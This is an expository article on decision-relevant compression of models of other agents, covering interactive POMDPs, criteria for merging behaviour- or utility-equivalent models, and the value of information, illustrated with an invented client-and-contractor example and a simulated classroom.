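# Decision-relevant compression of models of other agents

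## What does it mean to compress a model of another agent for a decision?

In economics, game theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a program. Agents that share an environment do better if they can anticipate one another, so each needs some model of the others. A bank's model of a borrower may be a credit score, and a chess player's model of her opponent may be a hunch that he avoids exchanging queens. Every usable model leaves out almost everything about the agent it describes, and compressing a model means choosing what to leave out.

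Whether the choice is good depends on what the model is for. In *Minimal Mental Models*, Pynadath and Marsella give the example of a schoolteacher. To keep order, she wants to know which pupils dislike each other. If she is also planning a picnic, she wants to know who prefers pizza to hamburgers. She could also track their taste in music, but she would expect little benefit.

The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) gives the most general definition of a model. A model is a function that takes in part of the observed interaction and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, its goals, or a class of behaviour like "aggressive". The *modeller* is the agent that has to decide, and the *counterpart* is the agent it models. A *history* is the record of their interaction so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action,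 or the probabilities of its actions, after every possible history, including histories that never occur. A *belief* is a probability distribution over whatever the modeller is unsure of, and a *best response* is the policy that earns the modeller the most against a given policy of the counterpart.

### A client and a contractor

In this invented example, a client is deciding whether to give jobs to a contractor she has never used. She can hand a job over, inspect the work, or decline to hire. Of the contractors on the market, 79% are careful and always deliver, 20% are careless and fail on 30% of their jobs, and 1% are conditional, meaning they do small jobs perfectly but defect on large ones. The client's payoffs are as follows.

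| | Small job | Large job |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over, contractor delivers | +10 | +100 |
| Hands over, careless contractor fails | −10 | −100 |
| Hands over, conditional contractor defects | never happens | −1,000 |
| Inspects | 7 | 70 |
| Declines | 0 | 0 |

The client is the modeller, and before the first job she assigns probabilities of 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01 to the three types. The rare type shows *conditional defection*, meaning that it cooperates in all ordinary circumstances and defects when a particular condition holds, which here depends on the size of the job. If she has only given out small jobs, any contractor's response to a large one is *off-path behaviour*, meaning behaviour in situations that have not arisen in the interaction she has observed.

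Suppose she now simplifies her model, for instance by forgetting the conditional type. The price of doing so is the *value loss*, the expected payoff she gives up by acting on the compressed model instead of the full one. Write $m$ for the full model, $c(m)$ for the compressed one, $\mathrm{BR}(\cdot)$ for the best response to a model, and $V(\sigma \mid m)$ for the expected payoff of policy $\sigma$ when $m$ is true. Then

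$$L = V(\mathrm{BR}(m)\mid m) - V(\mathrm{BR}(c(m))\mid m).$$

Both terms use the full model $m$ to score choices. The compressed model affects $L$ only through the choice it leads to, so the client cannot eliminate her loss by leaving out the contractors who would cause it. $L$ cannot be negative as long as the counterpart behaves the same way whichever model the modeller uses. This assumption fails once the counterpart can find out how the modeller sees it.

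A compression is *lossless* if $L = 0$ and *lossy* if $L > 0$. This is a weaker standard than the one for computer files, where lossless means that one can restore the original exactly. A client whose insurer requires her to inspect every job can forget the three types and lose nothing, even if she can never reconstruct them, because inspection yields the same whoever does the work. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reports the same standard from research on single-agent planning, where a compressed belief is lossless if the quality of the decisions does not suffer.

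### Internals, policy and predicted actions

The deepest models of another agent represent its beliefs, its goals and the computation that leads from them to an action. Pynadath and Marsella represent an agent as a set of beliefs, a set of available actions, a utility function that scores outcomes numerically, and a procedure, SOLVE, that turns these into a policy. A conditional contractor might be in debt, might despise rich clients, or might have worked out that only a large deposit is worth stealing. In all three cases, SOLVE would return the same policy of delivering small jobs and running off with the deposit on large ones.

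A modeller who stores only that policy discards the motive but keeps everything the contractor would do. She can go further and store only the actions she predicts in the situations she expects to meet. If she expects only small jobs, she records "delivers" for both a conditional contractor and a careful one. She can then no longer tell them apart from her records, so she has no warning if she later has a large job to give.

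Most decisions don't require modelling the counterpart's internals, since payoffs usually depend on what the counterpart does and not on why. Pynadath and Marsella name some exceptions. A teacher may prefer being liked to being feared even though both produce perfect obedience, and a team may gain from its members sharing beliefs about the plan whether or not their behaviour requires it. A more practical reason to keep internals is that they allow predictions where there is no behaviour to go by. The client who knows about the debt can make a guess about a medium-sized job, while the client who has only a list of past deliveries has no grounds for one guess over another.

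Implemented systems tend to use shallow models of other agents. *Learning Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy* describes trading agents that represent others as functions from situations to actions, without modeling their "interior". In *TradeWar* (2026), a benchmark in which language-model agents negotiate trade deals, each agent keeps a short profile of its counterpart, covering trust, predictability and tendency to concede. Fixed rules update the profile based on what the counterpart signs, how its demands change and whether it delivers the agreed terms, so a counterpart that under-delivers is rated lower even if its messages are friendly.

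### Putting the counterpart inside the decision problem

The standard mathematical description of one agent acting under uncertainty is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of states of the world, actions, the probabilities with which actions change the state, the observations the agent may receive and their probabilities, and a reward for each state and action. The agent never sees the state directly, so it keeps a belief over states and revises it after every action and observation. The agent can then discard its past actions and observations, because the belief is a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that supports decisions as good as those made with all the information it replaces.

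Nothing in a POMDP stands for another agent. If there is one, its actions have to go into the transition probabilities as noise, like weather. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, changed this with the interactive POMDP. For a modeller $i$ and a counterpart $j$, they replace the set of physical states $S$ with a set of interactive states,

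$$IS_i = S \times M_j,$$

so that each state pairs a condition of the world with a model of the counterpart. A model $m_j$ has three parts: the history of what $j$ has observed, a function from such histories to probabilities over $j$'s actions, and a description of how the environment supplies $j$ with observations. The modeller's belief now covers both the world and the counterpart, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that it is still a sufficient statistic for everything the modeller has observed.

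Some of the models in $M_j$ are crude. One assigns equal probability to each of $j$'s actions; another, known as fictitious play, assumes that $j$ draws its actions from a fixed distribution which the modeller has to estimate. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call these *subintentional*. An *intentional* model instead credits $j$ with beliefs, preferences and rational choice, and since $j$'s beliefs may concern $i$, a model of $j$ can contain models of $i$, which can contain further models of $j$. The number of such layers is the *nesting level*. Crude or elaborate, a model bears on the immediate payoff in the same way. Usually the modeller's reward $R$ depends only on the physical state $s$, its own action $x$ and the counterpart's action $y$. To find what $x$ is worth on average, the modeller weights the reward for each possible $y$ by the probability that the model gives to it:

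$$\bar{R}(x; s, m_j) = \sum_{y} \Pr(y \mid m_j)\, R(s, x, y).$$

All the machinery inside $m_j$ then comes down to a probability for each action of $j$.

Their worked example is a game with two doors. One hides a tiger (−100 for whoever opens it) and the other a prize (+10). A player can also listen, which subtracts 1 from its payoff, and hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. With two players, if either opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door for the next turn, and earlier growls no longer help locate it. Suppose $i$ has no idea where the tiger is and knows that $j$ doesn't either. To update its belief, $i$ first solves $j$'s problem and finds that $j$ will listen. Then $i$ works out what $j$ might hear, which will lead $j$ to assign a probability of either 0.85 or 0.15 to the tiger being on the left. For $i$, the probability that the tiger is on the left and $j$ thinks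 so is 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425, while the probability that it is on the left and $j$ thinks it is on the right is 0.075. Finally, $i$ uses its own observation. A growl from the left and no creaking door raise its probability for the left to 0.85.

The game also shows how the same compression can be harmless for one decision and costly for another. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared the full treatment with a POMDP that folds $j$ into noise, in which each door opens with probability 0.1 on every turn. With one turn left the two give identical values, because nothing $j$ does on the last turn can affect $i$'s payoff. With two turns left the explicit model promises more, since it takes into account that $j$ will act differently when the end is near. With three turns left the gap widens, because $i$ can now also follow what $j$ has learned: on the second turn it expects $j$ to listen with a probability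 of about 0.97, where the noise model is stuck at 0.8. (These figures compare what each model promises its user. They do not measure what the noise policy would earn against a real $j$, so the gap is a sign of value loss and not its exact size.)

A simpler construction is often enough. In *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025), the modeller assumes that every other agent follows a policy from a fixed list. Each combination of policies defines an ordinary one-agent problem, and the modeller needs only a probability for each policy, which it updates as it observes the other agents. The contractor example has this form.

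### Why the space explodes

The client needs only three numbers because her contractors' behavior doesn't depend on what she thinks. If the conditional type watched her for signs of suspicion and held back when it saw them, she would need a model of its belief about her. That belief would change with everything it noticed, and she would have to track it without seeing what it saw.

Zeng and Doshi (2014) show in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* how quickly the number of models can grow. If an agent starts with $|M|$ models of another agent that has $|A|$ actions and $|\Omega|$ possible observations, it can have up to $|M| \times |A| \times |\Omega|$ models after one step, because each combination of model, action and observation may produce a different belief. In the two-player tiger game, a player who listens may hear any of six combinations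 of growl and creak, so one model can become six after one turn and, if no two coincide, 216 after three. Zeng and Doshi slow this growth by merging models that predict the same behaviour.

Nesting multiplies the work again. With at most $M$ models at each level and $l$ levels, solving an interactive POMDP means solving on the order of $M^l$ ordinary POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. Solving an ordinary POMDP over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the problem's size and no limit on time. Over an infinite number of steps, it is undecidable, meaning no algorithm solves every case.

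Even these counts assume a finite list of initial models. In the tiger game, $j$'s belief about the left door can be any number between 0 and 1, so the simplest intentional models already form a continuum, and $i$'s belief about them is a curve over that continuum. A belief nested one level deeper is a distribution over curves. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz point out that describing such curves may take any number of parameters, and they prove that a computable belief at this depth must leave some possibilities without a probability. If the nesting never ends, a perfect modeller would have to model the counterpart's model of the modeller, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi liken the impossibility of doing this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Some compression is therefore unavoidable, even with a very large computer.

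### Predicting well and choosing well

One might compress a model of another agent to keep its predictions accurate or to keep the decisions made with it good. A perfect model would serve both aims, but once the model has to be imperfect, they favor different compressions.

A language model can predict another agent's moves well and still choose its own badly. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had language models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. They measured prediction by the share of the opponent's moves that a model forecast correctly, and choice by regret, which is how far the model's payoff fell short of the best response's. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, forecast 96.8% of the moves correctly, but its regret was 0.971 points a round, where a win is worth 1. Acting on its own forecasts would have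 reduced that to 0.048. In the group's early trials, models had spread their moves about evenly over the three options, which is safe against an unknown opponent but wasteful when the opponent never changes its move. Llama 2 is an old model, but the problem has persisted, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses it as the "knowing-doing gap".

A model can also play better without forecasting its opponent well. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) scored forecasts separately from actions and payoffs in a repeated game of hide-and-seek against simulated opponents whose true action probabilities were known. Training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good moves raised its payoff in both roles against the opponent that reasons most deeply about others. Yet the trained model's forecasts on recorded games had a mean squared error of 0.131, against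 0.052 for always answering "fifty-fifty". That test covered only six short games and asked for forecasts in a different format from live play, so the exact gap means little, but it is still hard to credit the better play to better prediction. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, had trouble inferring the opponent's beliefs. Given the true beliefs, it chose the best action in 96.3% of 54 decisions, up from 66.7%, whereas having it write out its own estimate of those beliefs did not reliably improve its forecasts.

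The agents in those cases failed to connect a forecast to a choice. A modeller that always plays the best response to its model can still go wrong because of what it chose to model. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this problem "objective mismatch" in reinforcement learning, where programs learn to act by trial and error. The designer fits the model to make observed data likely, then uses it to earn reward, but a better fit need not lead to more reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, gives the example of a model that learns from video. If its capacity is limited, it may use that capacity on the background, which fills most of the picture, and miss the small moving objects that matter for control.

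The client's conditional contractor is one contractor in a hundred, and he differs from a careful one only on large jobs. Removing him from the model therefore barely changes its score for predictive accuracy, even though he is the only source of the −1,000.

One can instead fit the model to the decisions from the start. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) counts two models as equivalent if they give the same results in the calculations a planner uses to value its options, for a stated set of policies and value functions. A small set leaves many models equivalent, some of them far simpler than the truth. As the set grows, fewer models qualify, until only a perfect description of the environment is left. Similarly, if the client will only ever give out small jobs, she can treat careful and conditional contractors as one type without making worse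 decisions, but if her model must work for any job she might think of, it has to distinguish them.

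## When can two models of another agent be treated as the same?

Pynadath and Marsella give a procedure for deciding which models a modeller can merge. The modeller starts with an empty list, considers the candidate models one at a time, and adds each one only if no model already on the list can replace it. Pynadath and Marsella propose three tests of whether one model can replace another.

### Three tests

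The first test is *behaviour equivalence*. The modeller solves the candidate $m$ and a listed model $m'$, and drops $m$ if their policies are identical. Two conditional contractors with different motives for stealing the deposit count as the same under this test. A careful contractor and a conditional one count as different, even if the client has no large jobs to give, because the test does not depend on what she plans to do.

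*Utility equivalence* takes her plans into account. The modeller works out its best response to each of the two models and scores both responses against the candidate's policy:

$$u_{\text{right}} = V(\mathrm{BR}(m)\mid m), \qquad u_{\text{wrong}} = V(\mathrm{BR}(m')\mid m).$$

It drops $m$ if $u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}} \le 0$. This difference is the value loss $L$ defined earlier, with $m'$ in place of the compressed model. Suppose the client has only large jobs. Handing one to a careless contractor is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 on average, and handing one to a conditional contractor is worth −1,000. Inspection yields 70 with either, so she would inspect both. She therefore loses nothing by mistaking one for the other, although they behave quite differently.

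The third test, *approximate utility equivalence*, replaces the zero with a threshold θ, so the modeller drops $m$ if $u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}} \le \theta$. Pynadath and Marsella suggest that a modeller could also compute all the losses first, then choose the θ that gives a list of manageable size. The modeller could also test the worst-case loss instead of the expected loss, which would suit a client who fears a single ruinous job more than a series of small losses.

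The modeller computes only what it would lose by using $m'$ when $m$ is true, not what it would lose by using $m$ when $m'$ is true. This is enough for a single deletion, because $m'$ stays on the list. But the two losses can differ greatly. If the client mistakes a careful contractor for a conditional one, she inspects a large job that she could have handed over and loses 30, whereas the opposite mistake loses her 1,070. With θ = 50, the outcome therefore depends on the order in which she happens to consider the two types. If the conditional type is on the list first, she drops the careful type and inspects everyone, but if the careful type is first, she keeps both.

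Pynadath and Marsella claim that with a threshold of zero the final list is minimal, in that removing any model from it would cost the modeller something. Ties are an exception. A contractor who fails on 15% of large jobs leaves the client indifferent, since handing over and inspecting are both worth 70. If he comes first and she would hand him the job, she has to add the careless type after him. The careless type alone would have served for both. (The test uses "≤ 0" and not "= 0" because a wrong model can occasionally earn more than the right one, if the counterpart has also misjudged the modeller. Pynadath and Marsella expect such gains to disappear as the counterpart learns.)

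### A bully and his teacher

Pynadath and Marsella tried the tests in a simulated classroom with a bully, his victim, an onlooking pupil and a teacher. The bully is the modeller and decides whether to pick on the victim. His payoff combines the victim's weakness, the onlooker's laughter and his own power, which punishment reduces. The teacher cares about the power of all three pupils, but the bully does not know how much weight she gives to each. If her weights add up to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, there are 66 possible teachers. The same grid gives 66 types of bully.

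The teacher can do nothing, or she can scold or punish the bully, the onlooker or the whole class, which makes seven actions. She chooses one for each of four situations, since the bully may attack or not and the onlooker may laugh or not. This gives her 7⁴ = 2,401 possible policies, but she chose only 8 of them across all 4,356 pairings of a bully with a teacher. Most of the others make no sense for her. For example, she has no reason to punish the bully for leaving the victim alone and then ignore him when he attacks.

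With so few policies in use, behaviour equivalence reduced the 66 teacher models to 4 for eight types of bully and to 5 for the other 58. Utility equivalence reduced them further, to between 2 and 4. For example, a bully who cares only about hurting the victim does not mind punishment, so he can merge models of teachers that differ only in whether the teacher punishes him. But he must still distinguish models that differ in whether the teacher punishes the onlooker, because a frightened onlooker stops laughing, and the laughter also hurts the victim.

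The third test showed how much payoff the bully would lose by dropping some of the remaining models. Seven types of bully could use a single teacher model, which amounts to not modelling the teacher at all, and lose at most 10% of their expected payoff. Another 14 types could not use a single model even if they were willing to lose 100%, because the wrong model would have left them with a negative payoff. One type still needed four models when allowed to lose 25%, and dropping just one of them could reduce his payoff by up to half.

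The fall from 66 models to 4 or 5 depends partly on the grid's spacing. Steps of 0.01 would give 5,151 teachers, and if they still chose among a handful of policies, the compression would look far more impressive even though the bully's problem was the same. The 8 policies out of 2,401 are better evidence, because they show that the two parties' interests rule out most conceivable behaviour. However, the simulation covers only a single exchange, in which the bully knows the onlooker's preferences and assumes that the teacher knows the bully's. A teacher would have reasons to use more of her policies in a longer interaction, or if she were unsure what kind of bully she faced.

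### What happens to the probabilities

If a modeller spreads its belief over several models and deletes one, it must reassign that model's probability. Utility equivalence compares models two at a time, as if the modeller were certain of each, so it can mislead a modeller that is unsure which model is right.

The client can run into this problem with her large jobs. If the careful, careless and conditional types have probabilities of 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01, handing over a large job is worth 79 + 8 − 10 = 77. Inspection is worth 70, so she hands it over. The careless and conditional types are utility equivalent for her, since she would inspect either one if she recognised it. But if she merges them, keeps the conditional type as the representative and gives it their combined probability of 0.21, handing over seems to be worth 79 − 210 = −131, so she inspects and loses an average of 7 on every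 large job.

*A Value Equivalence Approach for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Conroy, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) merges two models of the other agent if the modeller's best policy has the same expected value whichever of the two is on the list of models. Whether two models can be merged therefore depends on the other models on the list. In the paper's simulation of one drone intercepting another, the attacker can take different routes to its target without changing the defender's best policy. In the computer game StarCraft, merging by value shortened the list of opponent behaviours by 20–30%. That was enough to solve problems seven steps long, for which merging by behaviour ran out of memory.

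Two models can have equal value, however, and still require different responses. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who knows her opponent always plays rock can win every round, as can one who knows her opponent always plays paper. But if she treats the second opponent as the first, she plays paper against paper and wins nothing. Conroy and colleagues prove that their merging changes the expected value by no more than a chosen tolerance, but they compare the values predicted under each model, and the modeller may earn less than predicted.

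Behaviour equivalence avoids both problems. Zeng and Doshi prove this for interactive dynamic influence diagrams, which represent an interactive POMDP as a network of variables, with one node that holds the candidate models of the counterpart. They call a set of models *behaviourally minimal* if it contains exactly one representative of every group of behaviour-equivalent models. Any member of a group will do as its representative $\hat m$, provided that it takes over the probability of the whole group $G$:

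$$\hat b(\hat m \mid s) = \sum_{m \in G} b(m \mid s).$$

Here $b(m \mid s)$ is the probability that the modeller gives to model $m$ if the world is in state $s$. To see why nothing is lost, take a decision with one turn left. Every model in $G$ predicts the same action $y_G$, so the modeller's reward for an action $x$ is the same for all of them, and it comes out of the sum:

$$\sum_{m\in G} b(m\mid s)\,R(s,x,y_G) = R(s,x,y_G)\,\hat b(\hat m\mid s).$$

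The group and its representative therefore contribute the same amount to the value of each action. Zeng and Doshi extend the argument to longer horizons by induction. Models with the same policy also give the modeller the same chances of seeing each observation, so replacing a group with its representative does not change the modeller's later beliefs about the groups either.

In the tiger game, let $p$ be the probability that the counterpart $j$ gives to the tiger being on the left. With one turn left, $j$ opens the left door if $10(1-p) - 100p$ is greater than −1, the payoff from listening. This happens when $p$ is below 0.1. By symmetry, $j$ opens the right door if $p$ is above 0.9, and in between it listens. The continuum of possible models therefore reduces to three groups, one for each action. Suppose the modeller $i$ gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to $j$ holding beliefs of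 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5. Then $i$ can delete the second model and add its probability to the first, and the chance that $j$ opens the left door stays at 0.5. The modeller has to do this calculation separately for each position of the tiger, because a player who has heard growls is more likely to believe the truth.

When more turns remain, models must agree on later moves as well as the first to be treated as the same. In one of Zeng and Doshi's examples, models with the same three beliefs all begin by listening. If the next growl comes from the right, the first two open the left door while the third listens again, so only the first two can merge. Models that differ can also become equivalent later. After that growl, the third model has the same remaining plan as the first would have had after a growl from the left. Zeng and Doshi's program checks for such matches before it updates a model. If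 the resulting plan already exists, it transfers the probability to that plan instead of creating a duplicate.

Merging models into groups greatly reduces computing time. In the tiger game, planning four turns ahead took 5.8 seconds with all the models and 0.47 seconds with one per group. At eight turns, the full version ran out of memory, while the merged version took 10.5 seconds. Computing time still grows with the number of turns, though more slowly, and the merged version took just over two hours to plan 14 turns ahead.

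Zeng and Doshi also tried a coarser grouping, *action equivalence*, which merges all models that predict the same action on the current turn. The number of groups never exceeds the number of actions available to the counterpart, however far ahead the modeller plans. But models in the same group can predict different later actions, so the modeller usually has to average over those predictions and may expect a sequence of moves that none of the original models predicts. Grouping by action did little harm in the tiger game, but in a simulated chase, a drone that grouped its models of a fugitive this way earned only about 57–62% of the reward it earned with an approximate version of behaviour equivalence.

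### Comparing only the start of a policy

Checking whether two policies are identical itself takes a lot of computation. One can write a policy as a tree that branches on each observation the counterpart might receive. With two possible observations per turn, a 20-turn plan has 524,288 paths. Zeng, Doshi and colleagues (2011), in *Utilizing Partial Policies for Identifying Equivalence of Behavioral Models*, proposed treating two models as equivalent if they prescribe the same actions for the first $q$ turns and the beliefs they lead to after each path are close. The reasoning is that an agent's belief is a sufficient statistic for its history, so two agents with the same preferences and beliefs will act alike from then on.

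The depth $q$ depends on how quickly the environment erases differences between beliefs. *Improved Use of Partial Policies for Identifying Behavioral Equivalence* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2012) measures the gap between two beliefs by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical. If the divergence starts at $D_0$ and each turn removes at least a fraction $\gamma$ of what is left, then after $q$ turns it is at most $(1-\gamma)^q D_0$. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $D_0 = 1$, seven turns bring it below 0.01. In the tiger game $\gamma$ is 0, because the tiger stays where it is while both players listen, so the user has to set the depth by hand. Zeng and colleagues also stop following a path as soon as the beliefs on it are close enough. With this refinement they planned 20 turns ahead in the tiger game in about 2.5 seconds. They report no result for comparing whole policies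 at that length.

The method gives up some accuracy because beliefs that are close can still lead to different actions. With one turn left in the tiger game, a player with a belief of 0.09 opens the left door and a player with 0.11 listens. The divergence between those beliefs is about 0.002, while some of the tiger experiments tolerated 0.2 or more. As the tolerance shrank, the average reward in the experiments approached that of exact merging. Zeng and colleagues also bound the error in the counterpart's expected payoff, but not in the modeller's. A player whose belief is very near 0.1 expects almost the same payoff from opening the door as from listening, but the choice may matter a great deal to the modeller, because opening the door makes the growls the modeller heard earlier worthless.

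Close beliefs imply similar behaviour only if the two models also have the same preferences, and Zeng and Doshi warn that the error may grow if they don't. This matters for conditional defection because a careful and a conditional contractor may agree about every fact of the job and differ only in what they want. If the first large job comes after turn $q$, their actions and beliefs match in the partial comparison, so it merges them.

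### Conditions for a safe merge

The modeller has to solve the models before it can tell which ones to ignore, and solving them is much of the work that compression was meant to save. Testing for utility equivalence also requires computing the modeller's own best response to each model. Conroy and colleagues note the apparent paradox that computing the values means expanding every model they hope to prune, so they estimate the values from records of past games. Zeng and Doshi solve a random sample of models, plus any whose beliefs are not close to one in the sample, and assume that the rest behave like their nearest neighbour. This assumption has the same weakness as the partial comparison. Even without shortcuts, compression can reduce the total work if the modeller uses the shorter list many times. In the tiger game, the program solves the initial models at the start and then has less to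 compute on every later turn, when each surplus model would have produced several more.

The tests also assume that the true model is among the candidates. If the client has never heard of conditional contractors, she can test careful and careless ones against each other, find no loss in any merge she makes, and still lose 1,000 on her first large job. A run of perfect small jobs would make her more confident that she is dealing with a careful contractor. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Diversifying Agent's Behaviors in Interactive Decision Models*, observe that most work on interactive influence diagrams assumes the true behaviour is present. They generate new candidates by extracting representative sequences of observations and actions from the policies the modeller already knows. They use these sequences to build new policies, and keep a limited number that differ widely from one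 another. This makes the candidates more likely to include the true model but doesn't guarantee it, and it lengthens the list that merging had shortened.

Merging two models may worsen one modeller's decisions even if it doesn't affect another's. In the classroom, different bullies needed different lists for the same 66 teachers. Even behaviour equivalence depended on the bully, because the teacher chose her policy with a particular bully in mind. Pynadath and Marsella add that a better-behaved pupil might care less about the teacher's punishments than about her plans for lessons. The horizon also matters. In the tiger game, the ranges of belief that lead to the same policy tend to shrink as the players look further ahead, so a list that was sufficient for one turn may be too short for three. A modeller whose goals or horizon change has to go back to the original candidates, so it needs to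 have kept them or be able to generate them again.

Exact behaviour equivalence is also demanding because it compares whole policies, including what the counterpart would do in situations that never arise. This off-path behaviour can determine which situations do arise. A bully who expects punishment may leave the victim alone, and then he never sees the teacher punish anyone. If he merged a strict teacher with a lenient one because both had quiet classrooms, he would discard the only difference that affects his choice. A careful and a conditional contractor may likewise have identical records after a hundred small jobs. The exact test still separates them, because solving each model also yields its response to a large job. The test therefore requires models that can be solved for situations nobody has observed, and a record of past behaviour does not supply such models.

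Shortcuts can remove this protection. To save time, Pynadath and Marsella suggest comparing two policies on a random sample of their entries. If the policies have 1,000 entries and differ in only one, a sample of 50 will miss the difference 95% of the time, however much that entry matters to the modeller.

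## How much is one more detail about another agent worth?

A random sample can miss the one entry that matters because every entry has the same chance of being in it. A modeller that cannot check or store everything would do better to start with the details worth most to it. Intelligence services have the same problem. In *A Value for Information*, an article the CIA released in 1996, Oldham asks whether it is worth more to know the exact number of Soviet intercontinental missiles or of Soviet interceptors. The answer affects which collection systems a government should buy.

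The usual measure of a detail's worth is its *value of information*, the rise in expected payoff from learning it before choosing an action. Ronald Howard set out the theory in *Information Value Theory* (1966). The modeller first works out the expected payoff of its best action given what it knows now. It then finds the best action for each answer it might get, averages the payoffs over those answers, and subtracts the first figure. If getting the answer would reduce its payoff by more than this difference, the modeller should choose without it.

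When the information concerns a counterpart, the answer is often a group of possible types. A *partition* divides the types into groups so that each type is in exactly one. A modeller that keeps the partition knows which group the counterpart belongs to but cannot tell the members of a group apart. Let $p(t)$ be the probability of type $t$, and let $u(x,t)$ be the expected payoff of action $x$ against that type. The value of a partition $\mathcal{P}$ is

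$$\mathrm{VoI}(\mathcal{P}) = \sum_{G \in \mathcal{P}} \max_x \sum_{t \in G} p(t)\,u(x,t) \;-\; \max_x \sum_{t} p(t)\,u(x,t).$$

In the first term the modeller chooses a separate action for each group $G$, and in the second it must choose one action for all groups. The value cannot be negative, because the modeller can choose the same action for every group. It is zero if one action is best for all of them. Merging two groups loses, on average, exactly the value of distinguishing them, as long as the modeller gives the merged group the right probabilities.

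### What the client's distinctions are worth

The table shows the client's average earnings per job in the contractor example, depending on which contractors she can recognise. The last column gives the amount of information involved.

| The client can recognise | Small job | Large job | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8.8 | 77 | 0 |
| Careless contractors | 9.4 | 83 | 0.72 |
| Conditional contractors | 8.8 | 87.7 | 0.08 |
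| All three types | 9.4 | 93.7 | 0.80 |

If she can't tell the contractors apart, she hands over every small job. Careless contractors bring in only 4 on average, but inspecting their work would bring in 7. Recognising them is therefore worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 per job. Telling conditional contractors from careful ones is worth nothing, since she would hand small jobs to both.

On large jobs she also starts by handing everything over, which earns her 77 on average. Recognising careless contractors lets her earn 70 from them instead of 40, which adds 0.2 × 30 = 6 to her average. Recognising conditional contractors turns a loss of 1,000 into a gain of 70, which adds 0.01 × 1,070 = 10.7. She should pay up to 10.7 per large job for a background check that exposes conditional contractors, even though 99 out of 100 checks will find nothing.

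A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one answer is nearly certain, hearing it tells the client less. Finding out whether a contractor is careless gives her 0.72 bits on average, and finding out whether he is conditional gives her only 0.08, because the answer is almost always no. Yet on large jobs the second fact is worth more than the first, and about 16 times as much per bit. If she had room in her records for only one of them, she would earn 83 per large job by keeping the first and 87.7 by keeping the second. Howard objected to measuring information by probabilities alone, as Claude Shannon's theory does, because doing so ignores what is at stake.

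The value of a detail also depends on what else the modeller knows. Suppose 3% of contractors are conditional and 77% are careful. Handing over a large job is now worth 55 on average, so the client inspects everyone, which is worth 70. Learning who is careless is worth nothing to her, because the remaining contractors are still too risky to trust and she would keep inspecting everyone. But if she can already recognise conditional contractors, learning who is careless is worth 6 again. A modeller that values each detail separately and deletes the worthless ones may therefore delete one that would have been useful in combination with another.

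Most information about a counterpart is imperfect. With the original probabilities, suppose the client can see how a contractor did on five small jobs before she gives him a large one, and that careless contractors fail on each job independently. About 17% of careless contractors get through all five without a failure. The record exposes the other 83%, so it is worth 0.83 × 6, or about 5, on the large job. A record of fifty small jobs would be worth nearly 6, but no record of small jobs could be worth more than that, because conditional contractors do small jobs perfectly.

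### Summaries that are safe for every decision

These calculations apply to one decision at a time. In 1953 the statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem that compares two sources of information across all decisions. Source B is a *garbling* of source A if someone who sees only A's output could produce B's by merging some outputs or adding random noise. By Blackwell's theorem, A is at least as valuable as B for every decision, whatever the payoffs and initial probabilities, if and only if B is a garbling of A.

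A summary is always a garbling of the information it summarises, so a modeller that uses its information perfectly never gains by summarising. Whether it loses depends on whether an equally informative record can be generated from the summary. The client can reduce a contractor's record to the number of jobs and the number of failures. She forgets the order of the failures, but the order had no bearing on his type. Anyone with the two numbers could make up an order at random, and the result would be as good a guide to his type as the true record. The two numbers are therefore a sufficient statistic, and the client can safely forget the rest for every decision that depends on his type.

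If the summary discards information about the type, the theorem guarantees that some decision will suffer. Whenever a summary merges two types that are both possible, a bet on which of the two the contractor is will pay more to someone who can tell them apart. A large job is such a decision for the client who merges careful and conditional contractors, and the merge costs her 10.7 on average. A lossy model of another agent can therefore be good enough for some decisions, but not for every decision.

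The theorem also leaves many pairs of summaries unranked. For example, neither a list of careless contractors nor a list of conditional ones is a garbling of the other. The first list is worth more on small jobs, and the second is worth more on large ones.

### When knowing more makes the modeller worse off

So far the contractor has behaved the same way whatever the client knew about him. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* extends Howard's theory to cases where competitors may change their behaviour when one of them investigates something. In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990) study a "maven", an outsider who has information that matters to the players of a game but does not play. The maven changes the game by choosing what to tell the players. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir describe his power by the set of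 outcomes he can make the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of policies in which no player would gain by changing its own policy alone.

Learning a detail about another agent can leave a player worse off. Suppose a job is worth 100 to a client and will cost a contractor either 40 or 60, with equal probability. He can find out which only by visiting the site, which costs him 5. The client then names a price, and he accepts any price that covers the cost of the work.

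| | Contractor visits | Price | Client's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client does not know his cost | Yes | 60 | 40 |
| Client will know it, but he is unaware of this | Yes | 40 or 60 | 50 |
| Client will know it, and he is aware of this | No | None | 0 |

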